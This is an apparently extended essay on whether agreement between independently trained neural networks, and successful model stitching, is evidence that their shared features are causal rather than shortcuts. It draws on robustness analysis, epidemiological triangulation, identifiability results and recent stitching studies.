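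Training some of the models on different data can raise the ratio above that ceiling, which no number of extra seeds could do. If two of the five models learned from photographs in which the shortcut fails, and so acquired it with probability 0.3, like any other artefact, the ratio for unanimous agreement would rise from 2.7 to about 22.

The comparison is even less favourable for the claim under test, which concerns features that predict the label equally well. That condition removes most accidental features, because they predict little, and leaves mainly causes and shortcuts. If each model finds a cause with probability 0.8 and a shortcut with probability 0.9, agreement among five models gives a likelihood ratio of (0.8/0.9)⁵, or 0.55, which favours a shortcut. Finding the feature in exactly one of the five would favour a cause by 14 to 1, the opposite of what the claim implies. Swapping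 the two probabilities reverses both results. Among equally predictive features, then, agreement mostly reflects how easy a feature is to learn, and it is evidence of causation only if causes are easier to learn than shortcuts.

All these probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the true share of shortcuts. The toy model also gives every causal feature the same chance of being learned, and leaves out features that are stable effects of the outcome. Agreement between two near-identical networks counts as much as agreement between two very different ones. Features are matched perfectly in the toy model, whereas real matching produces false pairs and misses true ones. Artefacts other than shortcuts also occur independently in it, but real models with the same architecture will share some of its quirks. Allowing for false pairs and shared quirks would make agreement even weaker evidence.

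### What can agreement between false models confirm?

Orzack and Sober (1993) sharply criticized Levins's proposal in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. As Weisberg (2005) reconstructs their argument in *Robustness Analysis*, scientists may know that at least one of the models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. A result that follows from every model is sure to be true only if at least one model is true. But scientists use robustness analysis because all their models are simplified, and therefore false.

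Weisberg accepts the logic but thinks it applies to arbitrary sets of models, and that real cases have more structure. His example is the simplest model of predators and prey. In it, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is

ρ = rb/m

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, and b is the rate at which captured prey become new predators. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so ρ falls and the prey gain relative to their predators. The same thing happens in a model that limits the prey population and in one where predators can eat their fill, although other behaviour of the original model disappears.

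For Weisberg, the agreement supports the conditional statement that, other things being equal, a pesticide will favour the prey if a system has the structure these models share. Whether a particular lake or field has that structure is a separate question, and the most reliable way to answer it is to examine the lake or field directly. Networks trained on the same photographs share a dataset and much of a training procedure. By the same reasoning, their agreement supports the statement that such data and training will produce a water feature, but it leaves open whether water plays any causal role in making an animal an otter.

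Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks this kind of reply misses Orzack and Sober's real objection. He reads them as objecting that nobody has shown how to ensure that the models are independent. Levins required his models to share a biological assumption, so they could hardly be independent in every respect.

Climate science is the best-known test of these ideas, because research groups around the world run different models of the same planet. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) examined whether agreement between models makes a prediction likely to be true, justifies more confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure, and called the findings "disappointing". When current models agree on an interesting prediction about future climate, none of the arguments Parker examined shows that the prediction is likely to be true, or even that scientists should be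 significantly more confident in it. Dethier, another philosopher of climate modelling, says this scepticism appears to be the consensus about predictions of the future.

People write most of a climate model's assumptions, whereas a neural network learns its features from data that the world partly produced. Agreement between networks is therefore evidence about something outside them, the photographs they were trained on. It does not by itself show that the features reflect the process that produced the photographs.

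### Which differences between models count?

Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other pollens, then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they all jiggled. Later experimenters varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. These experiments were far from independent, since most of them differed in only one respect and any flaw in the common set-up would have affected them all. Yet together they made a strong case that the motion came from within the liquid.

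They did so by ruling out rival explanations. If the motion came from some sexual drive in pollen, powdered rock should have stayed still, but it moved too. On Schupbach's account, a new detection adds something when the favoured explanation would lead us to expect it and a rival not yet ruled out would lead us to expect no detection. The overall difference between the tests doesn't matter, so a small change that tests a rival can add more than a large change that doesn't.

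This account explains why, in the otter example, adding more seeds soon stops helping. A water feature found in one model might be an accident of that training run. A second seed tests this explanation, and a few more nearly rule it out. But models might also share the feature because photographers find otters by rivers. In that case, we would expect the next seed to produce it just as much as if the feature were causal. Even a twentieth seed therefore can't help rule out this explanation, but a model trained only on otters photographed away from water could.

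Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts this account for Brown's experiments but doubts that it extends to models. The motion Brown observed and its explanation were both in the world. When several models of an epidemic all show an intervention working, their agreement is in "model land", and the intervention's success in reality doesn't by itself explain their results. The explanation must also include that the models are adequate for the question, and that this isn't luck.

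She illustrates the difficulty with a murder investigation. In Room B, either everyone saw the crime or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer. After the first person names a suspect, the rest are not worth questioning. In Room A, at most one person can be a witness, and people answer independently. Each further person who names the same suspect should raise the investigator's confidence, because it becomes more likely that the witness is among those who have spoken. Schupbach's account cannot account for this increase, since there is no explanation on which all of them are witnesses.

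When a shortcut is strong, a set of models trained on one dataset with different seeds is close to Room B, because all of them will learn the shortcut whether or not it is causal. A panel in which one model learned from better data than the others is more like Room A. But Room A's usefulness depends on the answers being independent, and Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, concluded that models cannot feasibly have the kind of independence that one prominent defence of robustness relies on.

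### Triangulation

Epidemiologists face a practical version of the same problem, because they often cannot run the experiment that would settle a causal question, such as assigning people to smoke for thirty years. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend combining approaches whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated. Ordinary observational studies are prone to bias from unmeasured differences in wealth and lifestyle. Studies that use inherited genetic variants as a stand-in for an exposure mostly avoid this bias, but a variant may affect the disease through something other than the exposure. If both approaches point to the same cause, no single bias easily explains the result.

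The authors set five minimum criteria:

- At least two approaches, with unrelated main biases.
- The same underlying causal question for every approach.
- Allowance for differences in how long, and at what age, people were exposed.
- An explicit statement of each approach's main biases.
- Where possible, a statement of the direction in which each bias pushes, and ideally some that push in opposite directions.

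Lawlor and colleagues also say that analysing one dataset with half a dozen statistical methods does not qualify, even if each method makes different mathematical assumptions. The methods all adjust for known differences between people, but they are affected by the same measurement errors and unmeasured differences, so when they agree, "the similar answer is likely to be the (residually) confounded answer". Lawlor and colleagues still consider the comparison useful for checking the statistical assumptions. Training several architectures on one set of photographs is a close parallel and has the same limited use.

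Training on different datasets more closely resembles what they call a cross-context comparison, in which researchers study the same question in populations with different patterns of confounding. They warn that the confounding may turn out to be the same in each population, and advise checking that the observable confounders do differ. With photographs, that means counting how often each animal appears near water in each source before drawing conclusions from agreement between the models.

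It also means choosing the panel in advance. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers deliberately picking complementary approaches that vary the method, the population or the measurements. A panel of whatever networks are available for download may contain dozens of architectures but only one or two sources of images.

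A panel of models would be most useful if its members were trained on data with opposite biases. Suppose one collection of images shows otters in water and beavers on land, and another shows the reverse. A network trained on the first can use water as a sign of otters, and one trained on the second can use it as a sign of beavers. Both may contain a water feature, and a researcher who only counts matching features would call it shared. But water raises the otter score in the first network and lowers it in the second, while an otter's body shape can raise it in both.

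## What would make models agree, with or without causes?

Suppose ten networks trained on river photographs all contain a water feature. Most theories of why separately trained models converge would predict this whether or not water is causal. One theorem ties good performance to causal knowledge, but only for agents that perform well under a very wide range of interventions.

### Identical predictions

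Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that two models with identical predictions must have nearly the same last layer. Results of this kind are called identifiability theorems, because they show when the data settle what a model has learned. This one covers many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2. Such a model turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M activations. It also has a vector g(y) for every possible answer y (an animal's name, or the next word), and it computes

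p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all the answers. Now take a second model, with f* and g*, that gives the same probabilities for every picture. The proof is short:

1. Divide the probability of "otter" by the probability of "duck" in each model. The denominators cancel.
2. Take logarithms. Then (g(otter) − g(duck))·f(x) = (g*(otter) − g*(duck))·f*(x).
3. Do the same for M pairs of answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model. The M equations together give f(x) = A·f*(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every picture.

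Step 3 requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 meets this requirement, with about 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), but a classifier with ten labels and hundreds of activations does not.

The proof does not involve causes. If someone labelled every watermarked photograph "otter" and every other photograph "duck", the proof would still hold, and two perfect models would share a representation of the watermark. Roeder and colleagues warn that models in this family may learn biased representations that are "fixed" for a particular dataset.

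Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, separate two properties. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining reproduces it, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. They prove an approximate form of statistical identifiability for inner layers, where the error depends on how much the later layers stretch or squeeze distances.

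To get from there to the hidden factors, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the factors are independent of one another and not Gaussian. They also have to assume that the process that turns the factors into images is smooth, reversible and nearly distance-preserving, and that the model reconstructs the images perfectly. The independence assumption fails for river photographs, because otters and water occur together.

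Even statistical identifiability usually does not determine the individual directions, because a matrix such as A can mix body shape with water. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are as independent as possible, can undo part of the mixing. For two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, ICA closed 25% of the gap between the best reordering of units and the best rotation. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, it closed nearly 60%.

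Nelson and colleagues also applied ICA to a network trained on microscope images of cells. These images contain "batch effects", differences that come from the laboratory or plate rather than the biology. After ICA, classifiers were better at detecting whether a gene had been disrupted on unseen plates. For the gene MTOR, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a random rotation and 0.5 for guessing. The gain is modest, but the example is useful because a network that represents its data faithfully will also represent the batch effects.

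### Nearly identical predictions

Real models never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee similar representations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, can be as small as we like between two models' predictions even when no linear map brings their last layers close together.

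Their construction starts with a model that places the pictures of each label in a cluster. A second model has the same clusters in shuffled positions, so the otters might be next to the lorries instead of the ducks. The label vectors g move with the clusters, so both models still give the same label the highest probability for each picture. Lengthening all the label vectors pushes the probabilities of the other labels towards zero in both models, so their predictions converge. In a simulation, the KL divergence between the predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map turns one model's layer into the other's, never exceeded 0.001.

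Networks that perform about equally well can also organise the same pictures differently. Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their last layers had a correlation of only 0.55. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so this pair doesn't illustrate the theorem itself.

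The follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a better measure of closeness. Logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) before the model converts them to probabilities, and they differ visibly even for labels that both models consider almost impossible. If d is the typical distance between the two models' logits, then

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

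where μ is the variance of the first model's logits along the weakest of their M main directions. The paper tested this by training "student" networks to copy a "teacher". On the 100-category version of CIFAR, students that copied probabilities reached an accuracy of 48% and a correlation with the teacher of 0.52. Students that copied logits reached 49% and 0.76. On pictures of birds, the teacher's last layer also encoded attributes such as the colour of the crest. A linear classifier could recover these from the logit students, with accuracy as little as 17 points below the teacher's, but it did barely better than guessing on the probability students.

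Good performance therefore does not force models to agree, so the agreement researchers observe needs further explanation. Model size and data seem to be part of it. Roeder and colleagues found that networks' last layers became more alike as the networks or the dataset grew. In Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 synthetic experiments, wider networks were also more alike. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) examined how strongly each token in a text influences a model's predictions. Models from different families hardly agreed about this until they could predict text better than a bigram baseline, which uses only the preceding token. From then on, agreement rose as their losses fell. We'd expect this if models converge on the statistics of their data, but they could then also agree on incidental features, such as the water in river photographs.

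### What two views have in common

Many image models learn without labels, by contrastive training. The network receives two altered versions ("views") of the same picture and learns to give them similar activations, while keeping different pictures apart. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved what this can recover. They divide the hidden factors behind a picture into content c, which is the same in both views, and style s, which may change. The network g minimises

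E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x̃ are the two views and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the activations spread. Any dependence on style would sometimes make the two views differ and so raise the first term. The entropy term stops the network from simply giving every picture the same activations. At the minimum, g(x) contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else.

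This result relies on several assumptions:

- A smooth, reversible function turns content and style into the picture.
- Every combination of content and style can occur, though some may be far more common than others.
- Content is exactly the same in both views, and every style factor has some chance of changing.
- The size of the network's output equals the number of content factors.

"Content" here means whatever the alterations leave unchanged, so whoever chooses the alterations decides what counts as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues demonstrated this with computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. When the two views were different crops of one picture, the network recovered the background colour perfectly (a score of 1.00), but its score for the kind of object was 0.28 with large crops and 0.14 with small ones. When they also distorted the colours, the object scores rose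 to 0.97 and 1.00 respectively, and the score for background colour fell to 0.02 or less.

Two crops of a photograph of an otter in a river will often both contain water, so by this standard water counts as content. Ten networks trained on such crops could all represent the water but not the otter.

Shared representations are also harder to interpret if content influences style. In one such simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the style factors from the learned content with a score of 0.80, because knowing the content was enough to guess the style. Similarly, a researcher who finds "water" in a shared representation may only be inferring it from the representation of the otter.

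*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) generalises this approach and shows that 30 existing results on recovering hidden variables follow from a single theorem. Suppose a block of hidden variables has a property that stays the same across several datasets, such as its exact values or its distribution. A network that preserves both the property and the information in the block will recover the block, though it may mix the variables within it. The researcher has to know which datasets share the property. The other variables also have to change enough that including any of them in the representation would break the invariance. Water in river photographs doesn't change enough to meet this condition.

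Many of these 30 results come from research on causality, but Yao and colleagues argue that the invariance need not be causal. Their example is a "nintervention" on a chain in which z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃. They replace the values of z₂ with random ones, while z₃ still depends on the old values. This makes no sense as an intervention, because changing a cause should change its effects. Still, z₁ and z₃ keep their distributions, which is enough to recover them under the theorem. Learning which variables cause which is a separate task that often requires real interventions.

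Invariance was more useful in their work on videos of ants, which aimed to estimate how a chemical affects grooming. The videos came from experiments with different settings and treatments, so the experiments can serve as environments. Penalizing differences in error between them reduced the bias of the estimate from 100% of the true effect to 20%.

### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of idealised agents, approach convergence from another direction. They ask when one agent can translate its concepts into another's, even if the two agents model the world quite differently. A latent is a variable that an agent infers rather than observes. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what both agents observe, such as the left and right halves of a photograph. A latent Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

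- Mediation: for anyone who knows Λ, X₁ carries no further information about X₂. In symbols, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε.
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≤ δ and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ δ.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time and is tossed in two batches of 1,000. Once the bias is known, one batch doesn't help predict the other, so mediation holds. Either batch alone is enough to infer the bias almost with certainty, so redundancy holds too. The bias is therefore a natural latent. If each batch were a single toss, mediation would still hold, but redundancy would fail.

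Now suppose the two agents assign the same probabilities to everything they observe. If the first agent's latent Λ satisfies mediation and the second agent's latent Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then Λ nearly determines Λ′:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε + 2δ

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once we know Λ. The case without errors shows why it is small. Each half of the photograph then contains a full copy of Λ′. Given Λ, the halves are independent, so the two copies are too. But a variable can be independent of its own copy only if it has a single possible value, so Λ must determine Λ′. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and the agents can translate in both directions.

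This is a strong reason to expect agreement, and it is closer to causation than the identifiability theorems are, because the effects of a common cause are often independent of each other once the cause is known. But it is the wrong kind of causation for the claim under test. Suppose every large patch of a photograph reveals whether the scene is a river, and the patches are otherwise unrelated. "River scene" is then a natural latent. The river caused the blue pixels but not the label "otter". A watermark covering the whole picture would also be a natural latent.

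Natural latents also don't always exist. The readings of two noisy thermometers in one room are independent given the temperature, but neither reading determines the temperature exactly. Even where a natural latent exists, the theorem doesn't show that a trained network has learned it.

### Agents that cope with interventions

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent needs a causal model to choose well under a large enough set of interventions. The agent is told how its environment has changed, then chooses what to do. If its choices are close to optimal across these interventions, an observer can use them to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its success. The error in the reconstruction shrinks to zero as the choices approach optimal.

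The toxin example from earlier shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent has to answer "ill" or "healthy" and scores a point if it is right, so its best answer is "ill" whenever the probability of illness exceeds one half. We want to find p, the probability of illness when somebody sets the dose to high. We tell the agent that this will happen with probability q, and that otherwise somebody will make sure the patient is healthy. The probability of illness is now q·p. As we raise q from zero, the agent switches to "ill" when q·p passes one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. (If p is below one half, we mix in patients who are certainly ill instead.)

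Repeating this with a low dose gives a different p, so the dose affects the illness. Forcing the symptom score up or down doesn't change the switching point, because the symptom is an effect. In the full proof, we repeat this for one variable after another while holding others fixed. A slightly suboptimal agent will switch a little early or late, which makes our estimates a little wrong.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with every mixture of "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores its causes. This range matters a great deal because, if nobody ever forces the symptom up or down, an agent can do very well by treating it as a sign of illness, and we can't tell from its choices which way the causation runs. A classifier that has to be right only about river photographs needs even less causal information. The theorem also assumes that the agent's choice doesn't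 alter the variables it is judging, and that the best choice differs between environments.

Two agents that meet these conditions would agree about causes, because both have to match the same world. But the evidence that they have learned the causes comes from how they perform under interventions, and we could test that with just one agent. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the causal information, but it doesn't show where the causal model is inside the agent, or that there is a unit or direction for each cause.

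### Features that are easy to learn

Networks can also agree because some features are much easier to learn than others. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer could compute, and the other half contained a hard one, which needed at least two layers. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

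They found the same pattern in pictures of coloured, textured shapes. The networks mainly represented colour when colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, and mainly represented shape when shape and texture did. This order was predictable before training, because colour was the easiest of the three to read from an untrained network's activations and texture was the hardest.

Easy features were also more consistent from run to run. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by their patterns of similarity between pictures. Two networks trained to recognise shape scored 0.62 on this comparison, and two trained to recognise texture scored 0.41. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62, so the baseline here is high.

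Models can differ more on hard features partly because there are more ways to compute them. A network can detect "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods use different intermediate features, and separate runs may learn different methods. Runs have much less room to differ on a feature that a network can read directly from its input.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to output an easy feature and a hard one separately, so that the features didn't compete. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature still accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. A comparison of whole layers could therefore show strong agreement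 between two networks mostly because they share an easy feature. However, some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or even reversed the bias.

How often something appears in the training data also affects agreement. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models converge on a shared table of which attributes belong to which objects, with each model adding its own bias and some noise. In their experiments, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones, a pattern consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency. Such a table could include "lives near water" as well as "has webbed feet", and "lives near water" may well be the more frequent attribute.

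The earlier toy calculation showed that when features are equally predictive, agreement favours whichever kind is easier to learn. These experiments suggest that the easier kind will often be the shortcut. Water fills much of the picture and has a distinctive colour, whereas a network has to assemble an otter's outline from many parts. But causal features can also be easy to learn, such as a zebra's stripes, which are simple to detect and are the reason people label the picture "zebra" and not "horse".

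Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, argues that a feature should recur across training runs before anyone treats it as more than a convenient visualisation, but accepts that recurrence doesn't fully guarantee causality. Song's argument concerns SAEs retrained on the activations of a single model, where a feature that disappears with a new seed is suspect. The argument is harder to apply to separately trained networks. If each network computes an otter's outline differently, a rule that keeps only matching features could discard the features for parts of the outline and keep those for the water.

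## What does it show when one model can be joined to another?

Two networks that compute an otter's outline in different ways may have few matching features, even if their layers do the same job. Model stitching can detect that the layers do the same job because it doesn't pair features. A researcher joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and checks whether the hybrid still labels photographs correctly. Researchers used to take success as good evidence that the two networks had learned much the same things. This interpretation became hard to defend in 2025, when one group built successful hybrids from networks that had learned quite different things, and even from random noise.

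### How stitching works

The front model f supplies the first layers, f₁, and the end model g supplies the last layers, g₂. A small joining layer T connects them:

h(x) = g₂(T(f₁(x)))

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train f and g separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer and keep f₁ and g₂.
3. Insert T, which is usually an affine map. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, T also applies the same map at every position. It can recombine the features at a position but can't move them around the picture.
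4. Train T alone, usually to produce the right labels on the training photographs.
5. Compare the hybrid with the end model on test photographs.

The usual score is the stitching penalty:

penalty = error of h − error of g

A penalty of about zero or less counts as success. T has to be simple, because a powerful T could learn the task by itself. But the models still need some joining layer, since two networks rarely arrange their features in the same way. In the earlier example, model A had one unit for the otter's body and one for water, while model B had their sum and difference, so T would only have to learn that rotation.

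### The early conclusion

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Their end model was AlexNet, an image classifier with an error rate of 43% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The front models were similar networks trained on ImageNet, on photographs of places, or on both. Without a trained joining layer, the hybrids were wrong more than 99% of the time. With a trained joining layer, replacing AlexNet's first layer with that of any front model did not raise the error. Replacing the first five layers raised it to 50% with the ImageNet network and to 65% with the places network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and interchangeable, and that later ones are more specific to the task.

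In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) took their results as evidence for a much broader conclusion, that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. They called this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, as opposed to a "snowflakes" scenario in which every trained network is different inside. When they joined networks that differed only in seed, accuracy fell by at most three percentage points, whichever layer they joined them at. Joining networks trained without labels to networks trained with them lowered it by at most five. A front model trained on 25,000 pictures improved an end model trained on 10,000. Untrained front models did badly, especially at later layers, which suggested that T alone did not explain the good results.

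They also listed it as an advantage that stitching ignores "spurious" features. If we add a thousand units of random noise to the front model, T can discard them because they are useless. But a shortcut such as water helps predict the otter label on river photographs, so training tends to make T keep it.

The first reason to doubt stitching was that it worked between layers that should not have matched. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined every ordered pair of 16 small image classifiers at every combination of layers. A layer of the front model could replace almost any layer at an earlier relative depth in the end model, although they had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. One possible explanation was that the networks keep most of the detail in a picture through all their layers. The other was that T was "hacking" the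 end model by giving it unfamiliar activations that happened to produce the right labels. A test of the hacking explanation was inconclusive.

### Colour patches and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks whose cues they controlled. They gave each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own background colour, so that either the shape or the colour was enough to identify it. Before stitching, they trained networks on altered versions of these pictures:

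- Shape networks learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape predicted the label.
- Colour networks learned to name the background colour, with a random digit in front of it.
- Patch networks learned to name the colour of a plain patch with no digit.

Every kind of front model joined successfully to a shape network at all five positions tested. On the pictures where colour and shape agreed, the shape network alone was right 97.8% of the time. When it was joined to the first layers of a patch network, which had been trained without any digits, it was right 99.9% of the time.

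A network trained on colour might still pass on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits altogether. They joined patch networks to a classifier of grey digits, then trained and tested T on plain colour patches. The hybrids' accuracy on patches was 100% at every position, compared with the digit classifier's 99.0% on digits. That difference means little because naming ten colours is easy. But the pictures contained no digit information, so the front model could not have been supplying the features the end model had learned to use. An untrained front model also reached 100%, so the control that had reassured Bansal and colleagues would have revealed the problem in this case.

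Smith and colleagues next removed the front model. They picked ten random vectors, one for each label, made thousands of noisy copies of each, and fed the copies straight into T. The hybrid with a shape network again succeeded. A larger classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 labels and an accuracy of 76%. Its later layers sorted 1,000 clusters of noise with 97% to 100% accuracy, although joins at the two earliest positions failed.

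They also joined an ImageNet network to a network that recognises birds from pictures of their songs. The hybrid sorted ten kinds of photograph with 88% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78% on its own task. This result is weaker than it sounds because they joined the networks just before the final layer, where T and that layer together form a linear classifier. The hybrid's accuracy was below 78% at every earlier position.

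### Why the joining layer can do this

Suppose the front model's activations form one tight cluster per label, with centres c₁ to c₁₀. For each label k, pick any point tₖ that the end model's last layers would give that label. T then only has to satisfy ten equations:

W·cₖ + d = tₖ,  for k = 1 to 10

An unrestricted affine map can solve all the equations as long as the cluster centres don't line up in some special way, which random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost never do. The equations are the same whether the front model clustered the pictures by shape, by colour or at random.

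A convolutional T has less freedom, which makes the colour result more revealing. Near the start of a network, a plain patch produces almost the same activations at every position, apart from effects at the edges. T applies the same map at every position, so its output is equally uniform. It can't be translating colours into the shapes of digits, so it must be producing uniform activations, unlike those of any digit, that the classifier happens to label correctly.

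Smith and colleagues found two more pieces of evidence for this explanation. When they widened the noise clusters, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, below the digit classifier's accuracy on digits. They also joined a network to itself and trained T with every label shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well at later layers, even though the network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart.

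The same thing could easily happen with otters. Suppose the front model represents only water, the end model relies on body shape, and water appears in the river photographs of otters but not in those of the other animals. T can turn the activation for "water" into one that the end model treats as an otter's body. The hybrid would fail on an otter in a dry enclosure, but the test would miss this because its photographs come from the same rivers.

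### Matching activations directly

If training T on the labels invites this, an obvious alternative is to leave the labels out. In direct matching, T tries to reproduce the activations that the end model would have had at the join. With g₁ for the end model's discarded first layers, the two objectives are:

- Task training: minimise the error of g₂(T(f₁(x))) on the labels.
- Direct matching: minimise ‖T(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖.

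*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the methods on a basic requirement. A layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer of its network, and among the layers of a network trained from another seed, it should be most similar to the corresponding one. The paper used ten convolutional networks and ten vision transformers, a different architecture for images, and measured how often each method picked the right layer.

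| Layer to identify | Task training | Direct matching | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, convolutional | 64% | 100% | 13% |
| Itself, transformer | 24% | 100% | 8% |
| Counterpart in another seed, convolutional | 35% | 66% | 13% |
| Counterpart in another seed, transformer | 10% | 12% | 8% |

The failures of task training within a single network are striking because T started from a direct match, which is already perfect when a layer is joined to itself, and training moved it away from that match. Balogh and Jelasity built detectors for unusual activations in a layer, and in most cases these separated T's output from normal activations almost completely. This is good evidence for the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm. When direct matching gave a high similarity score, the activations it produced mostly looked normal.

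Direct matching penalises every mismatch at the join, including those that the later layers would ignore. A small mismatch can also grow on its way through the network. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) found that a close match at the join did not guarantee similar features at the end, and that training T to match the final features worked better. Direct matching also doesn't remove the otter problem. If water and otters always appear together, T can map "water" onto the end model's average activations for an otter, which look normal.

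### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a theory of what stitching measures. A layer may contain information that a simple predictor can't extract, so they count only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. For stitching, the family consists of the end model's last layers, with or without one of the permitted joining layers in front. The usable information about the label that the end model's layer has and the front model's layer lacks is then

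max(0, lowest loss of any hybrid − loss of the end model)

Here the stitching penalty is expressed in terms of the training loss, with negative values set to zero. A penalty of zero means that the front layer has everything the end model needs to predict this label, but the two layers may still contain different information about the picture.

Joining two models without losing accuracy doesn't show that they contain the same information about the label. Suppose the front model separates otters from beavers and the end model confuses them. The hybrid can still match the end model's mediocre accuracy. The difference shows up only in the reverse join, with the weaker network in front. Almudévar and Ortega therefore build both hybrids, divide each one's accuracy by that of its end model, and take the lower ratio as the score. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, the two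 directions often gave clearly different results.

Testing the join in both directions still would not have detected the colour networks. Smith and colleagues reversed the join between a patch network and a shape network. On pictures where colour and shape agree, the shape network's first layers raised the patch network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. According to the theory, both joins succeed because colour and shape are each enough to determine the label on these pictures.

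The choice of task matters for the same reason. Almudévar and Ortega tested the same networks on 100 fine image categories and on the 20 broader groups containing them. Similarity was almost always at least as high on the broad groups as on the fine categories. Success at a simple task like "otter or not" is therefore weak evidence of a shared representation. The strongest evidence would be reconstructing the whole picture, though a layer that allows this contains information about the water as well as the otter. Their experiments cover only image classifiers joined to others of the same broad type, and the scores depend on how well T was trained.

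### Testing what the front model ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a more demanding test. They argue that ordinary stitching fails because it never examines which differences between pictures each network ignores. Their version has three steps:

1. For each training picture x, start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the front model's activations at the join are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
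2. Train T on these artificial pictures, with the end model's own response to x′ as the target.
3. Measure how closely the hybrid's predictions agree with the end model's on ordinary pictures.

Suppose again that the front model represents only water and the end model relies on the body. If x shows an otter in a river, x′ must produce the same water activation but needn't contain anything like an otter. The end model responds to x′ as it would to any picture without an otter, and T learns to reproduce that response whenever the water activation appears. The hybrid therefore disagrees with the end model on a real photograph of an otter in a river. If both models relied on the body in the same way, x′ would have to contain whatever they both respond to, and T would learn the right connection.

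This result depends on training T on the end model's response to x′. When Athanasiadis and colleagues trained T on the original labels instead, the artificial pictures gave much the same results as ordinary ones. With those labels, T gets no information about how the end model responds to x′.

They tried four front models with the same end model, a classifier of small photographs in ten categories. From most to least similar, the front models were:

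- the end model itself
- a network with the same training but a different seed
- a network that learned its features without labels, by contrastive training, and used labels only for its final classifier
- a network trained on pictures with added coloured pixels, whose colour gave away the category

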